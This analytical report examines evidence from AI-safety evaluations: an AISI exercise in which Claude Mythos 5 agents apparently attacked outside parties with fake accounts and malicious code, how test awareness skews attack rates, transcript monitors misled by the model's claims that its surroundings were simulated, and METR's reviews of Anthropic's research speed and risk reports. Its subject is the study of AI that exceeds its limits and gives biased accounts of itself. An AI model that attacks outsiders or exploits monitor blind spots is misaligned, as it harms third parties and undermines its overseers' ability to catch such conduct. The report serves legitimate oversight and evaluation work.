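Nine of 43 runs is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 36%. If the true rate were 10%, a sample of 43 would include nine or more such runs only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 36%, nine or fewer would be equally unlikely.

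Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent left public messages, accounts and other material that later agents found and used, so a single run could make misbehaviour in others more likely. If the 43 runs were only as informative as 20 independent ones with a similar result, the interval would widen to about 6% to 44%.

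Neither interval describes the risk in ordinary use, such as when a customer asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet. The intervals cover only the chance variation expected from repeating this exercise. AISI gave every run the same kind of hacking task, deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the cyber safeguards, and did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although other agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed.

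However, 43 runs were more than enough to detect the behaviour. At a true rate of 20%, even ten independent runs would have had about a 90% chance of showing at least one case. AISI found in three days a behaviour that Anthropic's much larger pre-release testing programme had not elicited, because AISI's exercise happened to create conditions in which the behaviour was common.

It did so by accident. AISI was measuring hacking ability, and the alert came from its general security monitoring because it had built no monitoring specifically for the evaluation. Like Anthropic, AISI then began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

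### Why the two rates can't be compared

AISI's rate of nine in 43 is almost 5,000 times Anthropic's rate of six in 141,006. The difference is very weak evidence of who was right, because the two organisations counted different things. Anthropic reported cases in which Claude had gained access to a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action directed at outsiders, including failed attempts. The attempt to get malicious code past the maintainer might not have met Anthropic's definition.

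The runs also differed. Mythos 5 had internet access by design in all 43 of AISI's runs. Anthropic's 141,006 runs covered several models and many exercises, and Claude may seldom have had both an open connection and a reason to look beyond its assigned target. A fair comparison would divide the number of incidents by the number of runs in which both were true. If there were 60 such runs, six of them would be 10%, at the edge of AISI's interval, but if there were 60,000, six would be 1 in 10,000.

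### What the tests before release had missed

When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it said that in tests the model behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and better than nearly all earlier Claude models. But it warned that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. After the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

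Anthropic's test scenarios had never included a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. The company has since built one in simulation. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 had looked similar on the old tests, but in the new exercise Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included some early exercises designed to teach a model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. The second left them out and scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the drop was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

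Anthropic is now reasonably confident that removing the exercises was a mistake. The tests had shown a small decline that could have been noise, and the company's staff clearly favoured the change. OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o in 2025, when it gave favourable user reactions more weight than a vague warning from testers. A change too small to distinguish from noise on one set of tests can still be large in situations the tests don't cover.

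### The model's account of itself

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the faulty test setup was more to blame than the models' own tendencies. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was part of a simulation, and Anthropic took this to be what the model believed.

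By September the company had changed its mind. It concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the models had been reckless. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

Anthropic compared Mythos 5's reasoning during the incident with its judgement outside it. It showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the computer systems in isolation and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces likely to be real, whereas the model had clearly labelled about 1% as real during the incident.

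Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with changes. Adding evidence that the systems were real made Mythos 5 much more likely to write that they might be real, but had little effect on what it did. When told unambiguously that it had reached the public internet, it did not publish the package by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions, and 27% of the time when the question promised that its answer would be private.

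The July report saw some cause for optimism in the research model, the newest of the three, because it stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic had warned against reading much into three isolated incidents. When the company later replayed the transcript from the point of that realisation, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original outcome may have been lucky, and Anthropic could learn very little from it about how the model usually behaved.

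The reasoning that misled Anthropic's staff would also have misled one of its monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts after the event and looks for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. In a test on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the claim that everything was simulated led it to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

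Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. In the research model's incident, the monitor raised flags only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it, and the monitor flagged nothing when given the actions alone. An overseer would do better to run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate cases where the results differ.

Other safeguards did better in Anthropic's tests. The cyber filters used in its public models would have blocked all three July incidents, and new monitors that can halt a run in progress reliably caught the behaviour. But Anthropic built the new monitors after the incidents, so their performance on those cases is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

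### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic and AISI both later tested newer models in simulations cut off from the real internet. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's results from 100 invented hacking exercises, which measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider unconnected to the task. In its own simulation, Anthropic counted a broader range of severely harmful actions, including faking an identity.

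| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | not reported |

(AISI thinks the figure for Opus 4.8 could have been higher if most of its runs had not reached a length limit.)

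Mythos 5 did worst in both simulations, but the rates for the newer Claude models differ greatly. An overseer might conclude from AISI's column alone that Anthropic had almost solved the problem with Mythos 5.1, and from Anthropic's alone that it was still common. The broader definition explains some of the difference. Anthropic also warns that its rates are probably too high, because the AI model running the simulation tries to provoke bad behaviour.

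The improvement is also limited to Claude. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's newer model attacked more often than its two predecessors.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model's suspicions can bias such a test. A model that concludes its surroundings are simulated, so that an attack would hurt nobody, may attack more readily than it would in reality. This simulation awareness can make the measured attack rate too high. Evaluation awareness can make the rate too low, because a model that works out that its behavior is being tested may hold back.

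GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were made up, so its 32% rate may exaggerate what it would do on a real network. Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. The newer Claude models, which rarely or never attacked, raised that possibility much more often.

Evaluation awareness could produce an apparent improvement. Suppose a model attacks in 20% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 5% of runs, the measured rate is 0.95 × 20%, or 19%. If its successor has the same tendency but suspects a test in 90% of runs, the measured rate is 0.1 × 20%, or 2%. The measured rate has fallen by almost nine-tenths, but the successor would be just as dangerous in a situation it took to be real.

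Running the test more often would not reduce this bias, and an independent auditor would reduce it only if the auditor's scenarios were harder to recognise. Opus 5.5 made no such attempt in 300 simulated runs, which rules out a rate above about 1% in these scenarios only if the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test.

An auditor could count only the runs in which the model didn't mention a test. But Anthropic wrote in its release assessment of Mythos 5 that models don't always say when they suspect one. The remaining runs might also be unusual in other ways. For example, they might be the ones in which an attack was hardest to carry out.

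### Two explanations for the improvement

AISI says it can't confidently attribute the lower attack rates of newer Claude models to better alignment, because greater awareness of being tested could also explain them. Anthropic puts more weight on training. It found that biased reasoning had declined across its released models and suggests that better training exercises are responsible.

Its best evidence is an experiment that started from a half-trained version of Mythos 5. A branch trained with more of the exercises about respecting limits averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same starting point, scored 4.1. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between different models because the two branches shared most of their training. But an AI grader produced the scores from simulated scenarios, and the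 extra exercises might also have made the model better at recognising such scenarios.

Anthropic and AISI differ mostly in emphasis about the cause, although XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents them as disagreeing. Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests and behave better in them, and AISI doesn't rule out that training helped.

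On the other hand, Anthropic also raises the possibility that some of the 31% and 33% reflects an unconvincing simulation. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in its simulation only when they had correctly stated that their surroundings were fake. AISI is less willing to excuse such behaviour, because Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings simulated when they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful actions as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

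AISI's replays of its own incident support that advice. The researchers took the progress summary that Mythos 5 had written just before the attack and added up to 16 details indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model went ahead with the attack in all 25 replays with all 16 details. When the researchers instead asked it directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

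This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement stopped the model. The difference may be due to position, since Anthropic put its statement in the most recent output, whereas AISI's details were part of a long summary. In another Anthropic experiment, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

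AISI had given the model internet access, so it would look better if the model was at fault, while Anthropic would look better if the test was. Even so, AISI listed its own configuration mistakes, and Anthropic withdrew its more flattering account of its own incidents. The two organisations also shared findings while they worked, so agreement between their reports is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

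## AI's effect on research speed: staff estimates and outside measurement

The effect of AI on the speed of a company's research is hard to measure because nobody can observe how fast the same people would have worked without it. Overseers want to measure it because models that speed up AI research help to build their own successors. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that, in some economic models, progress that now takes many years could take months if AI agents automated this research. Regulators and safety researchers would then have far less time to study each model before a stronger one replaced it.

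*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold that Anthropic's safety policy sets for AI's effect on research speed. The company reaches it when it sees, or expects to see, its models' capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible reason for the increase. Companies mostly judge how close they are to such a threshold from counts of code, internal benchmarks and surveys of their own staff.

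### Lines of code and internal benchmarks

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The company's *When AI builds itself* presents this as a sign of acceleration but calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what the figure implies about research. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers spend about half their time coding and half on other work. In a standard economic model, their output is then the square root of the product of the amount of code and the amount of other work. Eight times as much code, with no change in the other work, gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. His other models also gave more than twice as much research.

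These results assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with him. One suggested that AI might use 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and that about half the code might have very little value. The real increase would then be 8/(1.5 × 2), or 2.7 times, and the gain in research would fall to √2.7, or 1.6 times. Counting code for another year wouldn't settle this disagreement, which is entirely about what a line is worth. The count already covers everybody, so it has no sampling error.

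Internal benchmarks do not directly measure research speed. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. On another test, in which each new model is given some training code to speed up, the best result rose from about 3 times the original speed to about 52 times in under a year. But a researcher with faster code may still have to wait for a training run, or may be testing a bad idea.

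Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited these figures and that they appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public. A company selling shares benefits from appearing to do research quickly, but in a risk report it may benefit from appearing slower, because crossing a threshold brings extra obligations. An overseer therefore can't assume that incentives distort every estimate of research speed in the same direction.

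### METR's trials with software developers

In a randomised trial, nobody has to guess how long work would have taken without AI. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who submitted 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on, and the developers recorded their hours. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

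With so few people, METR could not measure the slowdown precisely, and the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. The developers' belief was 39 percentage points from the measured result and far outside that interval, so the trial was big enough to show that they had misjudged AI's effect. If precision grows with the number of tasks in the usual way, the break-even formula, σ²/b², gives about 15 tasks. Even a trial that small would, on average, have been a better guide than the developers' own estimates.

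The trial tested the AI tools of early 2025, and METR no longer treats its result as a description of current ones. In August 2025 it began a follow-up with 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these results in February:

| Trial | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025: 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
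| Late 2025: 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The follow-up had more than three times as many tasks, but METR trusts it less. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting problems that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR didn't allow AI.

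Random assignment could not correct for this, because the developers chose which tasks to submit before METR assigned them. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts 30 of them to 2 hours each and makes no difference to the other 70. Using AI for everything would save 240 of the 1,000 hours, or 24%. If the developer holds back 20 of the tasks that AI speeds up, AI would save only 80 of the remaining 800 hours, or 10%. If thousands of developers did the same, a trial would estimate the 10% very precisely but would still miss the 24%.

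The recorded hours were also less reliable than before, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes the firmer claim that newer models appear to cause "material acceleration". The intervals alone don't justify that, since both are consistent with no effect. The stronger argument is that developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the true time saving was probably larger than the measured one.

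### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The model had become too capable for most of the company's tests of how well it could work alone, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees' opinions. METR's first trial also had 16 participants, but METR timed their work.

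METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, examines the survey in detail. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 1% and those who put it at 45% would both have chosen that answer, so even a thousand such responses would not have shown that the risk was very low.

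METR rated this lack of detail a significant issue and the sample of 16 a minor one. It recommended adding an answer option such as "Very unlikely" for a chance below 1%, or letting respondents give any percentage.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Employees could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The main question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

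Five of the 16 employees did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only on the answers that implied more risk, so if any of the other 11 employees had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. The sample audits of cancer trials avoid this problem by randomly choosing which patients' scans to reread.

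Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. According to the summary of METR's original review, Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic could accurately have written that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and that one gave no direct answer. METR removed this criticism from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

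METR also objected that the survey asked about the wrong danger. AI could do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research. No employee would then have lost a job to a fully automated researcher, but AI progress could still have become much faster.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had found limits to what Opus 4.6 could do, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating any important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. An overseer who knew only that the auditor and the company agreed could not have judged the quality of the survey.

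### Larger surveys

Anthropic's later surveys were bigger. For Mythos Preview, released that April, an internal Slack poll drew about 130 responses. If staff shared a tendency to overestimate AI's effect on their speed, the larger sample could not correct it.

Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos made them around four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. The article describes this as very unlikely.

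METR (2026) tried to improve on such surveys with its own. From February to April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. It asked separately how much AI increased their speed and how much it increased the value of their work. The difference matters because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose someone spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works at the usual speed for the rest. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, even if the website has little value.

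The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked in three different ways how much more valuable AI made their work, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times. Two of those versions should have produced roughly the same answer but differed noticeably, so even careful respondents may not have had a stable figure in mind. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027.

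METR found respondents through GitHub, university directories, its own contacts and social media. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so the effective sample size for technical workers in general could be far below 349. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

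METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, so they may have been more realistic than everyone else. Or they may have overcorrected, or done work for which AI was less useful. The survey did not measure what anyone produced, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

The survey came from outside the AI companies and was more than 20 times larger than Anthropic's February survey. This avoids any interest the companies' employees might have in a particular answer, but respondents still had to imagine a month without AI, which METR's developers had done badly in 2025. METR recommends that companies also ask managers or people who study productivity, who may be better judges than the workers.

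### METR's assessment in November 2026

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined research at Anthropic more directly. Its team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

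METR mainly asked how much faster the models were improving, rather than how much faster people worked. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
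| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark index, models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the result also depends on METR's assumption about how difficulty was spread among the tasks, and that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. More benchmark runs would narrow the interval without showing which assumption was right. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

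Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's internal scores for unreleased models raised METR's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The addition also made a lasting change in pace look more likely than a single jump. Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who could see only the released models gained little from being independent. However, METR relied on Anthropic's scores and did not test the unreleased models itself, so any error in those scores would also affect its estimate.

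METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one employee thought hiring was the biggest. By October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

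### Twelve times faster at work, twice as fast overall

In informal Slack polls that October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence. But the estimate doesn't necessarily conflict with a doubling in the models' rate of progress, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training.

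Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of progress. She reasons that better methods are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding those methods, the work has to speed up by the square of that, or about four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as research goes faster. The staff's twelvefold estimate would then be roughly right.

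In July, Kwa had reached a much lower figure using Greenblatt's formula, in which the speed of overall progress rises with the speed of researchers' work to the power of 0.55. Doubling the speed of progress then requires researchers to work only about 3.5 times as fast, and working twelve times as fast would make progress almost four times as fast. By that formula, the staff were overestimating their gain more than threefold. METR's figure of about 2 therefore can't confirm or refute the staff's estimate until someone establishes how the two are related.

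### Whether the July models had crossed the threshold

In its public risk report that August, Anthropic described a significant gain in research speed from AI, but put it at less than twofold. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below twofold, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above twofold plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

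In a review published with the assessment, METR said it was plausible that the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration by November. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is far wider than the difference between 1.97 and 2, so the benchmark data could not show whether Anthropic was just above or just below the threshold. The choice of baseline could matter more. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, while METR used the average rate over a period that may have included a slow stretch. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% higher than that average, METR's 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. An overseer could remove this ambiguity, which more benchmark scores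 would not resolve, by requiring the company to fix the baseline in advance.

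## METR's reviews of Anthropic: access, redaction and independence

METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress in Anthropic's models had roughly doubled, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence from the published version, so readers could not check it. By then METR had been reviewing the company's risk reports for a year, on terms that kept changing. Those terms affect how much weight a review deserves, because access to evidence and freedom to publish it don't always go together.

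### From the 2025 pilot to the spring of 2026

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that there was very little risk that sabotage by Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic gave METR the full report, a draft critique by one of its own teams, sample data from earlier tests and interviews with key employees. METR also listed the assumptions its assessment depended on and asked Anthropic to confirm them. METR then asked for more detail on several points, including how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

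METR could ask for evidence that Anthropic hadn't volunteered, but it relied on the company to answer truthfully. METR's own measurements were mainly of how well the models performed on long software tasks, in tests it had run for other purposes. It acknowledged that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

METR's published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier version. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems by revising its report before publication, so anyone who judges METR's influence only by the published criticisms will underestimate it.

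METR also checked what Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report, mostly technical details about how it trains its models and filters their training data. METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. Only the redactions about how much more capable the new models were than earlier ones mattered to its conclusions, and Anthropic added a summary of that information after METR recommended it.

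The next review, in March 2026, covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) saw five passages that were missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Its main point of disagreement was that the model might recognise when Anthropic was testing it, which would make the company's alignment assessment less reliable.

In May METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research, which relied on a survey of 16 employees. The argument drew substantially on non-public evidence, but this time METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. Readers therefore had less assurance about the redactions than they had for the 2025 pilot.

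METR also tested some of Anthropic's safeguards directly. METR's *Updates* describe how one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research reported similar results at OpenAI. Such tests can reveal weaknesses that a company doesn't know about and so could not have put in a document.

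### The limits METR disclosed in its Frontier Risk Report

METR negotiated more freedom for the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four companies in February and March 2026. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit reports for approval, but none of the four companies had the right to approve this one. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, it wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small edits in response.

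METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one that was very hard to find and shut down. It also wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

Any company could withdraw, without public notice, before approving the use of its information. The report names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company withdrew. A company with embarrassing results would have the strongest reason to withdraw, so a report on the companies that stayed could make the industry look safer than it was.

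Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

METR acknowledged that its relationships with the companies, on which its work depends, influenced the design of the pilot, including the option to leave silently. They also made METR slower to object to redactions. "In some cases we refrained from making an unflattering claim," METR wrote, because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

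Leaving out weak claims is normally good practice, but if METR was stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones, the report would be too kind to the companies even if every sentence was true. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour about these pressures gives readers a reason to trust it, though they can't tell from it how large the effect was.

### The October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument

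Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment (acting on goals their developers did not intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight".

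Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change while Anthropic was reviewing the text. An unused veto can still influence what people write, and outsiders see only the reviews a company has not vetoed. The published review was so critical that the veto probably did little to soften it.

Anthropic based its argument on eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as doing harm without being noticed. Others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned, and whether monitoring and other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they were. Anthropic thought it "very unlikely" that a model had severe misalignment affecting all its behaviour without anybody knowing, but only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if one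 did.

The "very unlikely" judgement rests on four further claims, about experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, the training of the current models and the results of alignment tests. Two of these claims support only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderately strong claims can together support a stronger conclusion, but only if no single problem would undermine them all. If models had learned to recognise tests, both the experience with earlier models and the latest test results could be misleading. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

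Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR's reason for agreeing matters because models are becoming more capable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, a 1% chance that a misaligned model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. If the next model is no more likely to be misaligned but has a 20% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 1 in 100. An overseer who remembered only that METR agreed in October could keep relying on that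 verdict after the main reason for it had disappeared.

The doubt about detecting a higher risk limits what the agreement is worth even for the July models. Suppose an overseer starts out 80% sure that the risk is low. Suppose also that a review like this one would agree with the company 95% of the time if the risk was low, and half the time if it wasn't. The overseer's confidence after the agreement should be

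(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 88%.

If a review would wrongly agree only one time in ten, the same verdict would raise the overseer's confidence to 97%. The problem of statistical power therefore applies to reviewing an argument as well as to testing a sample.

Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public report. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the 2025 pilot, by contrast, METR thought disclosing the redacted details would have done little or nothing for transparency or safety.

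### Employee-like access from October 2026

METR carried out its misalignment review under older terms and expected the terms of later work to differ. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuous access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". The company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

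The METR team has six members, according to the Japanese newspaper article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). They can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team can, and they have company computers and office space. Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analyses, but it can redact information in set categories.

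Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions with as much of the evidence as possible.

Evaluators have more control over what evidence they see when they can search a company's systems themselves. An evaluator who can only send requests has to know what to ask for, and the company can interpret a request narrowly. With a login, the evaluator can follow a reference in one document to another that the company hadn't thought to offer.

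Even full access doesn't guarantee that reviewers will see everything relevant. Anthropic's staff overlooked a set of cyber evaluation transcripts until they were gathering material to share with METR, and six outsiders using the same tools could have overlooked them too.

Wider access also creates security risks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with access to several AI companies is an attractive target, which gives the companies a legitimate reason to limit what it can see or copy.

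### What Anthropic removed from the November assessment

METR did most of its assessment of research speed before the announcement. Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it had expected, including internal training metrics, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR alone decided on the methods and conclusions.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on that information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they were meant to hide.

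| Work | What METR relied on | Could a company block publication? | What could a company redact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, February to March 2026 | Internal models, its own tests and company information | No, but it could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information | Any non-public information about itself |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Yes | Any part; Anthropic redacted nothing |
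| Research speed assessment, November 2026 | Internal data, benchmark scores and interviews | No | Any non-public information; Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |

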